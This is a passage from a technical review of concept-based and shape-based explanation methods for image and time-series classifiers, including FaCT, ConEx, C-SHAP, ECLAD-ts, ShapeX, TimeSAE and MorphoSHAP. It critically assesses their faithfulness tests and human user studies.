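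The location results are stronger evidence than the existence results. The study calculates a concept's importance by multiplying its value by its weight for the class, so a concept has positive importance when both are negative. For example, the absence of red wings can be a sound reason to call a bird a crow, but the existence test counts "red wings" as an error because the bird has none.

### Building the concepts into the network

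*FaCT* avoids approximate importance scores by making the concepts part of the calculation. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image network and passes only the reconstructed activations to the later layers. The network consists of B-cos layers, which have no additive constants. Each unit multiplies its input by weights $\hat w$ of length 1 and then scales the result by how well the two align:

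$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,\big|\cos(x, \hat w)\big|^{B-1} .$$

For any one input, the network reduces to a single set of weights, $f(x) = \tilde W(x)\,x$. The class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's strength is exactly a sum of contributions from pixels. In one example, a yellow-colour concept accounted for 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

These sums are exact, but they have the same weakness as completeness for pixels. For example, when a B-cos unit with $B = 2$ and equal weights on two inputs receives (1, 1), it outputs 1.41, and each input contributes 0.71. Removing one input lowers the output to 0.50, a drop of 0.91, because the remaining input no longer aligns well with the weights. The two inputs have a positive interaction of 0.41, which the contributions don't show because they split it evenly.

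In practice, the contributions ranked concepts well. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked concepts first, the class score and accuracy fell faster than with rankings by gradients or Sobol indices. At one earlier layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse, because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision. Ranking by contribution still outperformed the other methods when the researchers protected this group from deletion.

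The concepts also help explain mistakes. When the network classified a basketball picture as volleyball, *FaCT* found that concepts resembling balls, jerseys and limbs supported both classes, while others supported only one. An ordinary attribution map for the same picture didn't make the cause of the error clear.

Accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points lower than that of the same B-cos networks without concepts. But the explanation is faithful to the new model, so someone who has to explain a conventional network already in use would have to replace that network.

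In a user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated each concept and rated from 1 to 5 how easily they could find a meaning in it. They rated *FaCT*'s concepts far higher than the network's plain channels. Highlighting the pixels responsible raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5, and by 2.5 for a concept that responds to upward curves. Some of the rise could be chance, because the plotted comparison includes only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting, and unusually low ratings tend to go up when another group rates the same concept. The study did not compare *FaCT* with CRAFT or with attribution maps of whole predictions.

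### Comparisons with pixel attribution

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, compare concepts with pixel methods on the usual removal tests. *ConEx* takes a list of attributes for each class from a language model and finds them in images with a segmentation model. A concept's direction is the average activation of 100 image segments that show it, minus the average of 100 segments that show other concepts. The method locates each concept in the picture and multiplies its map by LRP relevance. It then weights the map by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is set to zero,

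$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without } k)}{p(x)} ,$$

and adds up the weighted maps. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. IIA is a recent relative of Integrated Gradients, and Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that uses no gradients.

| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *ConEx* | 59.1 | 8.5 |
| IIA | 58.0 | 9.5 |
| Score-CAM | 56.9 | 12.0 |
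| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.1 | 11.5 |
| SHAP | 47.0 | 15.5 |

*ConEx* also performed best on two other networks and on bird photographs. However, it sets its weights by zeroing regions of the image and measuring how the output changes, which is close to what a deletion test does. When Elisha and colleagues replaced LRP with SHAP inside *ConEx*, the deletion area was 9.8, far better than the 15.5 for SHAP alone. The gain might come from the concepts or just from weighting compact regions by their effect on the output. Repeating the procedure with arbitrary segments would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

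The *FunnyBirds* test has a similar problem. *ConEx* scored 0.64 for marking only the important parts of the cartoon birds, compared with 0.54 to 0.61 for the pixel methods. But for this test Elisha and colleagues gave *ConEx* the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as its concepts, which are the same parts the benchmark scores.

*ConEx* is also poorly suited to revealing shortcuts. A language model describing a dog breed will list floppy ears but is unlikely to list a hospital tag or a watermark, and the method favors concepts that cover the object. TCAV had the same limitation in the experiments with planted tags. Excluding spurious cues is a weakness if the network relies on them, although Elisha and colleagues present it as a strength.

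Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT with pixel methods by asking people to study explanations and then predict a classifier's output on new images. A score of 1 means they did no better than people who had seen no explanations. For telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best pixel method, Grad-CAM, scored 1.34. For classifying leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best pixel method 1.13. For telling apart two kinds of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87 and no pixel method exceeded 1.00. Concepts therefore clearly helped in one of the three tasks, although predicting the output correctly does not show that the explanations were faithful.

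### Minimal sets of concepts

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of concepts that together explain a prediction, rather than scoring concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

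Abductive and contrastive explanations distinguish cases that a single score per concept does not. If a network needs both a hull and water to recognise a ship, the only abductive explanation is {hull, water}, and {hull} and {water} are each contrastive. If either is enough, {hull} and {water} are each abductive, and the only contrastive explanation is {hull, water}.

The method gets its concept directions from CLIP by encoding captions that mention each concept, and a learned linear map translates the network's activations into CLIP's space and back. One erasure procedure changes the activations $z$ to

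$$r = z - C G^{+}\big(C^{\top} z - t\big), \qquad G = C^{\top} C ,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the concept directions, $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$, and $t$ is zero for erased concepts and the original strength for the rest. The rest of the network then makes a prediction from the translated result.

Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers on photographs and satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. They grouped images by behaviour, such as correctly recognised cars or misclassified trucks. In most groups, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, and sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets. But one combination of algorithms found an average of 548 valid abductive sets for each image of a correctly classified car. In a user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, most participants preferred explanations with 32 concepts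 or fewer.

Some of the sets are implausible. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations, and one set for a misclassified lake was "smoke", "rat" and "duck". Canizales and colleagues suggest that their method can detect spurious reasoning in this way. A mismatch between the label and the direction seems more likely, because a satellite classifier is unlikely to have learned about rats. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the linear map may explain some of the differences between networks. Another erasure procedure changed the predictions of the VGG19 networks even when it erased nothing, so they dropped it for those networks.

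### Parts and their arrangement

Concept explanations mostly describe which parts or properties are present. CRAFT, TCAV and the weighted sum of Kumar and Ahuja have no term for how two concepts relate, and in the minimal sets each concept is either kept or erased. Locations help with only some relations, such as one part being higher than another. A sum can express this relation because the first part's score can rise with its height while the second part's score falls with its own.

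A score that adds a separate contribution from each eye can't express that the two eyes are level. Suppose each eye can be high or low, and the left eye contributes $a_H$ or $a_L$ and the right eye $b_H$ or $b_L$. Both level arrangements should score above some threshold and both crooked ones below it. This is impossible because the two level scores have the same sum as the two crooked scores, $a_H + b_H + a_L + b_L$.

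The minimal sets can be misleading for the same kind of relation. To save time, the search assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. This assumption fails for a network that predicts "match" when two concepts are both present or both absent. If an image contains both, erasing every concept leaves the prediction unchanged, so the search returns the empty set, which implies that no concept is needed, even though erasing just one would change the prediction.

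A concept can still encode a relation between parts. A network that detects whether two eyes are level must compare their positions in some layer, and the result may reach later layers as a single activation. A sparse autoencoder could find this activation and *FaCT* could trace its contribution. But it would be hard to recognise as a comparison, because the images that activate it most would all show ordinary faces, and people would probably label it "face" or "eyes". One could test for the relation by moving one eye in the picture and checking whether the activation disappears. None of these studies planted a relation between parts and tested whether a concept explanation recovered it.

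## Tests of concept explanations on time series

Concepts in photographs, such as stripes or wheels, have everyday names, but what counts as a concept in a time series is less clear. *C-SHAP for time series* defines a concept broadly as any unit at a higher level than the individual input values. It can be a property of the whole series, such as its trend, average level or scale (the size of its swings). It can also be a recurring shape, such as the QRS complex of a heartbeat, or a component that an algorithm learns from the data or from a network's activations.

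The network may not use a concept that is easy to name, such as a trend, and people may not be able to say what a cluster of activations found in the network represents.

### Parts of a decomposition

C-SHAP splits a series into six parts:

$$y = y_{\text{trend}} + y_{\text{level}} + y_{\text{scale}}\,\big(y_{\text{slow}} + y_{\text{var}}\; y_{\text{fast}}\big) .$$

The method fits a straight line for the trend and takes the average of what remains as the level. It then divides the rest by its largest swing, which is the scale. A wavelet filter extracts the slow changes, and a sliding window measures how the size of the fast fluctuations varies over time. The fast part is whatever is left.

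The method then computes Shapley values for these parts instead of for time points. To hide a part, it replaces it with the same part from each of 100 training series, recombines the series and averages the network's outputs. Six parts have only 64 combinations, so the method does not need to sample them.

In one application, recurrent networks used an accelerometer above the right knee to classify a person as standing, walking, sitting or lying, with 76% accuracy. Level and scale had the most influence, which is plausible because level reflects the angle of the leg and walking produces larger swings than sitting. In the other, networks predicted the remaining life of a simulated aircraft engine from 100 cycles of pressure readings, and the trend had the most influence. The only comparison with pointwise attribution uses a single engine recording, for which KernelSHAP spread small scores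 across time, while C-SHAP highlighted the trend. This comparison shows how the explanations look but doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model.

The scores come from querying the network, so the main doubt is about what the concept names, "trend" and "level", mean. Suppose a series rises steadily from 0 to 10, a network returns its average, 5, and the scores are measured against a series of zeros. If the fitted trend line starts at 0, it accounts for the whole series, so the trend scores 5 and the level scores 0. If the line is centred and runs from −5 to 5, the trend scores 0 and the level scores 5. The paper's definition allows either line, so the engine networks may be responding to high pressure rather than rising pressure.

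The explanation also changes with the decomposition. For one knee recording, scale ranked first under the six-part decomposition. Under a wavelet decomposition, for the same recording and network, the slowest component ranked first and the fast oscillation received little credit, probably because the wavelet decomposition spreads the size of the swings over several components. The filter threshold and window lengths were set by visual inspection, and the paper calls for user studies with experts and lay people.

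A variant of C-SHAP trains the network on the six parts as separate inputs, which guarantees that the network at least receives the concepts. Accuracy on the knee data was about the same, at 77%. However, like *FaCT* for images, this variant explains a new network rather than the one already in use.

### Clusters of activations

*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) introduces ECLAD-ts, a method that derives concepts from the network's own activations. It records the activations of several layers, stretches them to the length of the series and stacks them, so that each time step has a list of numbers describing how the network encodes it. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists, and each cluster is a concept. In a new series, the method assigns each time step to the nearest cluster, so it can highlight where a concept occurs.

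To score a cluster $c$, the method measures how the distance $G$ between the class scores responds to the samples in the cluster:

$$r_c(x) = \sum_{t \in c} \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_t} .$$

It averages this over all series that contain the cluster and scales the results so that the largest has a size of 1. If a series has several variables, each variable gets its own score.

Holzapfel and colleagues planted short patterns in three artificial datasets and trained 30 convolutional networks on each, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They compared ECLAD-ts with three other concept methods, but not with pointwise attribution. They measured agreement with the planted patterns by checking whether each method's clusters coincided with them and whether the matching clusters got the highest importance scores. ECLAD-ts had the best average agreement on importance in all three datasets. In the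 dataset with two variables, it was the only method whose clusters matched the patterns.

One network classified series by whether they contained a planted pattern. ECLAD-ts scored the uninterrupted background higher than the pattern, and Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, detecting only whether the background was intact. They may be right, but the score sums gradients over time steps, so the background could also score higher because it covers many more time steps than the pattern. A better test would interrupt the background with a different shape. If the network only detects whether the background is intact, it should respond to that shape as it does to the planted pattern.

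The sum can also miss a shape that the network relies on entirely, because it measures the effect of raising all the cluster's samples by the same small amount. A filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 detects a narrow peak, but raising all three samples equally leaves its output unchanged, so the peak gets a score of zero. The original method, designed for images, added up absolute values, which can't cancel. Holzapfel and colleagues kept the signs to distinguish concepts that widen the gap between class scores from those that narrow it.

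Holzapfel and colleagues also applied ECLAD-ts to recordings of actors who either drew a prop gun or mimed doing so. The clusters matched two movements already known to distinguish the classes: an extra lift at the start and an overshoot when lowering the empty hand. In sensor data from a metal press, a cluster marked the slopes that experts consider important. Both results show that the explanations look right to people who know the data. They tried between 3 and 20 clusters and chose the number for the published examples by eye.

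### Segments matched to learned shapes

ShapeX, from Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, uses shapelets, which are short, characteristic shapes that help to tell classes apart. It has four steps:

1. Learn a small set of shapes from labelled training series. Training rewards shapes that help predict the class, closely resemble some stretch of the series and differ from one another.
2. In the series to be explained, find the segments that match a shape.
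3. Compute a Shapley value for each segment by querying the network, with a straight line in place of each hidden segment.
4. Divide the size of each segment's value evenly among its time steps.

The result is an ordinary attribution map without signs, so it is easy to compare with maps from pointwise methods. Huang and colleagues planted shapes in series of 800 time steps. The class depended on the number or the type of shapes, which were either as tall as the background waves or taller. They also used heartbeats and treated the QRS complex as the part an explanation should highlight. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for a convolutional network.

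| Method | Number of shapes, same height | Number of shapes, taller | Type of shape, same height | Type of shape, taller | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Dynamask | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| TimeX++ | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| ShapeX | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

ShapeX is clearly better at finding the marked evidence. But step 1 learns from the class labels rather than the network's outputs, so the shapes describe the data. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that skipped steps 3 and 4 and used the strength of the match as the map, so the map did not depend on the network. On heartbeats, with a transformer as the network to be explained, this map scored 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the full method, 0.66 for TimeX++ and 0.42 for Integrated Gradients. The full method did cover more of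 the QRS complex, with an area under the recall curve of 0.70 compared with 0.38 for this map. Still, a map made without the network can beat most explanations of it on this test, so a high score is little evidence that an explanation is faithful.

ShapeX also scored 0.72 on heartbeats for all three types of network compared. Huang and colleagues regard this stability as a strength. Accurate networks may well all rely on the QRS complex, but shapes learned from the labels could produce the same stability even if the networks relied on different parts of the heartbeat.

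A removal test on 112 public datasets is better evidence about the networks. Huang and colleagues altered the lowest-ranked time steps and measured how well a transformer could still tell the classes apart. On average, ShapeX preserved performance best at every proportion removed. Keeping whole segments probably helps, because scattered points leave a jagged series. But equal-length segments, which are also unbroken, did worse than matched segments on the two datasets where Huang and colleagues tried them, so the matching itself also seems to help.

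### Components of a sparse code

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the series itself rather than to a network's activations. The encoder outputs the strength of each component in the series, and the decoder rebuilds the series from those strengths. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, sparsity, and a rebuilt series that gets the same prediction as the original. One further term encourages the encoder to recognise new combinations of components, and another encourages changes to different components to have distinguishable effects on the prediction.

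The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it also works with large pretrained forecasters such as Chronos 2. Its components have no names, but users can name them using labelled examples, much as in TCAV.

For the removal test, Oublal and colleagues switch off the relevant components, decode the remaining ones into a series $\tilde x^-$ and measure the squared change in output:

$$F(x) = \big\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x^-) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

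Higher is better. The table includes two pointwise methods and CounTS, which builds explanations from hypothetical changes to the series.

| Data | Integrated Gradients | TIMING | CounTS | TimeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.92 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 1.78 |
| Physical activity | 0.89 | 1.65 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Transformer temperature, site 1 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.60 | 2.12 |
| Transformer temperature, site 2 | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.09 |
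| Long jumps | 0.91 | 1.55 | 1.89 | 1.86 |

This test concerns the network's behaviour, but the formula doesn't adjust for how much of the series each removal changes. One component can extend over the whole series, so the comparison with time points is as uneven as it was for frequencies. The formula also includes any reconstruction error in the effect of the removal, although the measured error was small.

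A second experiment tests faithfulness more directly. It uses artificial series with spikes that point up or down and recur every 10 or 17 steps. Oublal and colleagues made 200 changes to the known ingredients of these series, such as the shape or spacing of the pattern, and recorded the effect on the network's output. They then made the corresponding changes to TimeSAE's components and decoded the result. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.94. The components can therefore be used to predict how the network reacts to a change in rhythm, which scores for single time points can't represent. The experiment didn't compare TimeSAE with another method, and it requires knowing which component corresponds to which ingredient.

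TimeSAE also has the highest average precision in locating important time steps, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On the first temperature dataset, Integrated Gradients scores 0.42 in one of the paper's tables and 0.62 in another, while TimeSAE scores 0.74 in both. Results from different papers are even harder to compare. For transformers classifying heartbeats, Oublal and colleagues report 0.79 for Integrated Gradients and Huang and colleagues report 0.42, but the two papers used series of different lengths.

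### Order and dependence between events

Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm if a sudden drop follows a spike, but not if the drop comes first or occurs alone. C-SHAP can't express this rule, because the spike and the drop would both fall mostly into the fast part of the series, which gets a single score.

If ShapeX considered all combinations of segments, it would give the spike and the drop half the credit each, as it would for a network that averages them. To save time, it considers only combinations of segments that are connected in time. If the spike and the drop are too far apart to be connected, it never tests one with the other present, and both get zero. Huang and colleagues also argue that their scores measure causal effects on the network's output, but their argument assumes that the effect of one segment doesn't depend on which others are present. That assumption is false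 for a network that needs both the spike and the drop.

ECLAD-ts has a better chance of separating a drop after a spike from a drop alone, because activations at one time step in the deeper layers of a convolutional network can depend on events more than a hundred steps away. The two kinds of drop could therefore fall into different clusters. The user would see two similar-looking drops in different colours and would have to work out how they differ. Holzapfel and colleagues leave the question of how concepts combine to future work.

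TimeSAE's decoder has explicit terms for combinations of components:

$$g(c) = \psi_0 + \sum_j \psi_1(c_j) + \sum_j \psi_2(c_j, c_{j+1}) + \dots$$

These terms describe how components combine to rebuild the series, not how the network combines them to make a prediction. If the series is the sum of a spike and a drop, the decoder needs no joint term, even if the alarm depends on both. The pair terms also cover only components adjacent in the list, and their order in the list need not match their order in time.

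One of the artificial datasets that Oublal and colleagues use contains series with two rises, two falls, a rise followed by a fall, or neither. A network can identify the mixed class by finding one rise and one fall, without using their order, because no class has a fall followed by a rise, even though the dataset seems to involve order. The ground truth marks the two stretches, and a map that highlights both gets a perfect score.

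A direct test would add the missing class and check that the network distinguishes the two orders. TimeSAE could then switch off the rise, the fall or both and compare the outputs to get the pair score used in interaction explanations. Decoding the same two events in reverse order would show whether their order also matters.

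## Studies of what people learn from the explanations

A reader can learn nothing from a correct explanation, so researchers also test explanations on people. In some studies, participants see a network's predictions with explanations and then predict its output on new images. In others, they say whether the network relies on a certain feature, such as a caption. Many studies simply ask people which of several explanations they like best.

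People can like an explanation whatever the network does, so their preferences can't show whether they have understood the network. Asking them to predict its output or identify the feature it uses can show this, because the network determines the right answer. But these two tasks don't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that helped its users without being faithful, and a faithful map can also mislead. If a network recognises an animal by its colour, the map marks the animal, and a reader may conclude that the network uses the animal's shape.

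### A caption and a border

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, describes an experiment with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed in the picture. The researchers trained four networks, each on a different training set. In one set the caption always matched the picture, and in the others a random word replaced it with some probability. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network used the object.

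Fifty people recruited online looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, four pictures at a time, and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

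The answer key is questionable, though, because high accuracy without captions shows only that the object was enough for the network. The caption may have been enough too, and in that case a map that marked the caption could be faithful and still count as wrong. Measuring accuracy on captions without objects would have helped to settle this.

Participants saw only attribution maps, so the experiment also doesn't show that people do better with concepts. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people were almost always right when they had TCAV scores. But in the original experiment, the researchers compared those scores with the answer key themselves.

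Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compared concept-based explanations with attribution maps. They fine-tuned two networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction. Each group of 25 saw explanations from only one method. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which makes a separate map for each channel of a layer, came with example images showing what each channel responds to.

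| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% |

Participants were also significantly more accurate with CRP than with SHAP or LRP. Although they did best with CRP, they rated it the least clear of the five methods, and rated Integrated Gradients and LRP the clearest. They were most confident with Integrated Gradients, the method with which they did worst.

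No group saw the example images alone, or the predictions with no explanation, so it is hard to tell which part of the CRP explanation helped. The result for Integrated Gradients may simply be due to the black baseline, which prevents the method from marking a black border.

Both experiments told people which feature to judge and put the evidence in one place, where attribution maps should work best. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that participants' knowledge of the border may have affected the results. People without such a hint probably do worse, as the unwarned participants did in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues.

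### Features that share the same pixels

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether explanations help people more than looking at inputs and predictions alone. Their computer-generated pictures show two kinds of animal made of blocks. The two kinds differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In the training data, colour helped to identify the animal when the legs were ambiguous, and the shape of the blocks, which ranged from cubes to spheres, was also correlated with the class.

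To check what the network had learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped 42% of the predictions, colour 7% and block shape 4%. Changing posture flipped about 3.5%, almost as many as block shape, but in no consistent direction. The answer key therefore lists posture as irrelevant, though a participant could reasonably disagree.

The 240 participants held academic degrees, watched three training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. Another saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered step by step to change the network's answer. A third saw concepts, displayed as rows of pictures with highlighted regions. Sixt and colleagues found these concepts by factorising the network's activations. Everyone then judged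 whether each of five attributes was relevant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people left after Sixt and colleagues excluded careless or confused responses.

| Participants saw | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Block shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by output | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
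| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Guessing would give 50% correct answers, so the concepts misled people. For example, 81% judged the background relevant, although the network largely ignored it. Participants' comments suggest this was partly because they expected a relevant feature to stand out alone, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, and colour, block shape and posture all lie in the same pixels.

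The concepts themselves may also have been poor. The five shown correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), and Sixt and colleagues did not arrange them by predicted class. The study is therefore strong evidence against this way of finding and showing concepts, but weaker evidence against concept-based explanations in general. It did not test attribution maps, though they would face the same difficulty with overlapping features.

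These differences explain much of why concepts did better than the alternative in the border study and worse here. Unlike a border, an animal's colour has no pixels of its own. The border study also compared CRP with attribution maps, while this one compared concepts with the network's predictions, which were hard to beat. Careless participants are an unlikely cause, since Sixt and colleagues screened theirs more strictly.

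Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, because they change a property instead of marking a location in the input. They also changed the background very slightly. Of the 21 people who said they noticed this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

Sixt and colleagues chose the relevance questions because users in their pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether they would use or recommend a network therefore does not measure what they have learned about it.

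### Predicting the network's answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked 1,150 people to learn how a network classifies pictures. Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its output on seven new pictures without maps, and went through two more rounds of study and testing. If the maps had been visible during the test, they could have revealed the answers without explaining anything.

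The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps. For huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% and people without maps 61.6%, a score of 1.34. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the network.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
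| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Striking regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Many earlier studies lacked a control group that saw no explanations. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) criticizes an experiment with text classifiers for this, since its participants might have done equally well without explanations. Colin and colleagues included such a group, so they could show that maps sometimes help. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped significantly with the husky network, which relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. Leaves may need finer maps because their useful features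 include veins and edges.

This conflicts with the caption experiment less than it seems. Participants here could compare the network's predictions across 15 pictures, with the maps as an additional hint, whereas participants in the caption experiment had to judge the importance of two cues from the maps. Integrated Gradients, one of the two methods in the caption experiment, also didn't help significantly in the husky task, which is the task most like that experiment.

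None of the maps helped people predict when a ResNet-50 would answer "kit fox" and when "red fox". The model had misclassified half of the pictures used. Colin and colleagues attribute the result to a gap that Fel also describes: the maps show where the important regions are, but not what in them affects the model's answer. They support this explanation with their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

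That correlation is based on only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. CRAFT's concepts did not help with the foxes either, which suggests that attribution's failure to show what the network sees is not the whole problem. The network's mistakes may not follow a rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures.

Colin and colleagues also compared the maps' usefulness with their scores on the deletion test, and found that maps with better scores were no more useful and, if anything, slightly less. This alarmed them because deletion scores guide much of the field's work. But a deletion score is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that faithful maps are less useful.

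### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how the number of concepts in an explanation affects people's predictions. They divided 125 participants into four groups. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see in a picture, and an explanation turned the ticks into scores for four scene classes. The fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Network's class predicted correctly |
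|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows the class that scored highest according to the participants' ticks. The study included only pictures for which the correct ticks would give the network's answer. Someone who recognised every concept would therefore have scored 100%, and all the errors come from people missing concepts or ticking absent ones. Real explanations would do worse, because they don't always match the network.

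The advantage over example pictures is also uncertain. With about 31 people per group and standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The examples took less time and required no list of concepts.

### Right and wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice when a network is wrong, with nearly 1,000 participants. The study covered Grad-CAM, BagNet and two networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from the training images.

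When participants saw one prediction at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, they saw four possible predictions for a picture, each with its explanation but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even so, they preferred a network with explanations unless one without them was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

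Poor results on these tasks are not evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. If a network mistakes one bird for another because their wings look alike, a faithful explanation highlights the wing and looks reasonable even though the prediction is wrong. The results do show that a convincing explanation is a poor reason to believe a prediction, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses explanations to catch errors.

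The comparison between methods is harder to interpret. One of the prototype networks makes its decision with a tree of 511 nodes, and Kim and colleagues asked participants to complete only the last two steps. Colin and colleagues object that such simplification is unfair, because complexity adds to the effort an explanation requires of its user. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that *HIVE* hides the strength of each match and groups the prototypes by class, which many of these networks do not do.

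### Shapes as the unit of attribution

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, September 2026) attributes a network's prediction to shapes instead of pixels. It divides a picture into connected regions that are brighter or darker than their surroundings, with small regions nested inside larger ones. It labels each region with one of eight sizes and one of six outlines, such as "circle" or "elongated", and computes the region's Shapley value by querying the network with some regions replaced by grey. An explanation might be that a large elongated structure supported the prediction and a small rectangle opposed it.

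This shows somewhat more than where the evidence lies, but the label describes the region's outline, which may not be the property that the network uses. Greying out a yellow school bus removes its colour as well as its rectangular shape, so the method attributes the effect to the rectangle even if the network responds only to yellow. The labels are also often wrong, and on 500 pictures of traffic signs the best version recovered the sign's true shape 74% of the time.

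In a user study, 43 people chose among heatmaps from four methods and picked *MorphoSHAP* in 60% of trials, compared with 15% for Grad-CAM. They knew the correct class and were told to look for maps that marked the relevant pixels, so a map that outlined the object neatly had an advantage regardless of what the network used.

The other task showed people the part of a picture that one of the methods had selected and asked them to name the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with *MorphoSHAP* and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. Prabhakaran and colleagues call this "forward simulation", which usually means predicting the model's output, but naming the object measures how recognisable the selected region is. Participants judged only heatmaps and masked pictures, not the names of sizes and outlines, which are the most original part of *MorphoSHAP*.

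### Time series

Studies of time series have relied heavily on users' preferences. *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (2021) warns that heatmaps may not suit long series with many channels, and calls for user studies that begin with expert interviews. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), people worked through forecasting cases with LIME and SHAP explanations, then rated their satisfaction from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements.

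The finding that users prefer similar examples to scored series dates from *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), in which online workers compared explanation methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. They preferred explanation by example, which shows training examples that resemble the input, for everything except text, where they preferred LIME, which marks words in the input. This makes sense because a marked word means something to a reader, unlike a marked sample of a waveform.

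People's preference for examples fits the good results for plain pictures in the studies by Sixt and Ramaswamy, but those studies tested images. Examples may teach people less about time series, because people have to see what the examples have in common. Two recordings with the same rhythm can look quite different if one starts half a beat later, and two that look alike may differ in the frequency the network relies on. Jeyakumar and colleagues measured which explanations people liked, so their result doesn't show whether examples helped anyone predict the network's output.

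CRP also uses examples, and Achtibat and colleagues applied it to both images and time series. They argue that reference examples can show what a channel responds to whenever the data can be plotted, but their border study used only photographs.

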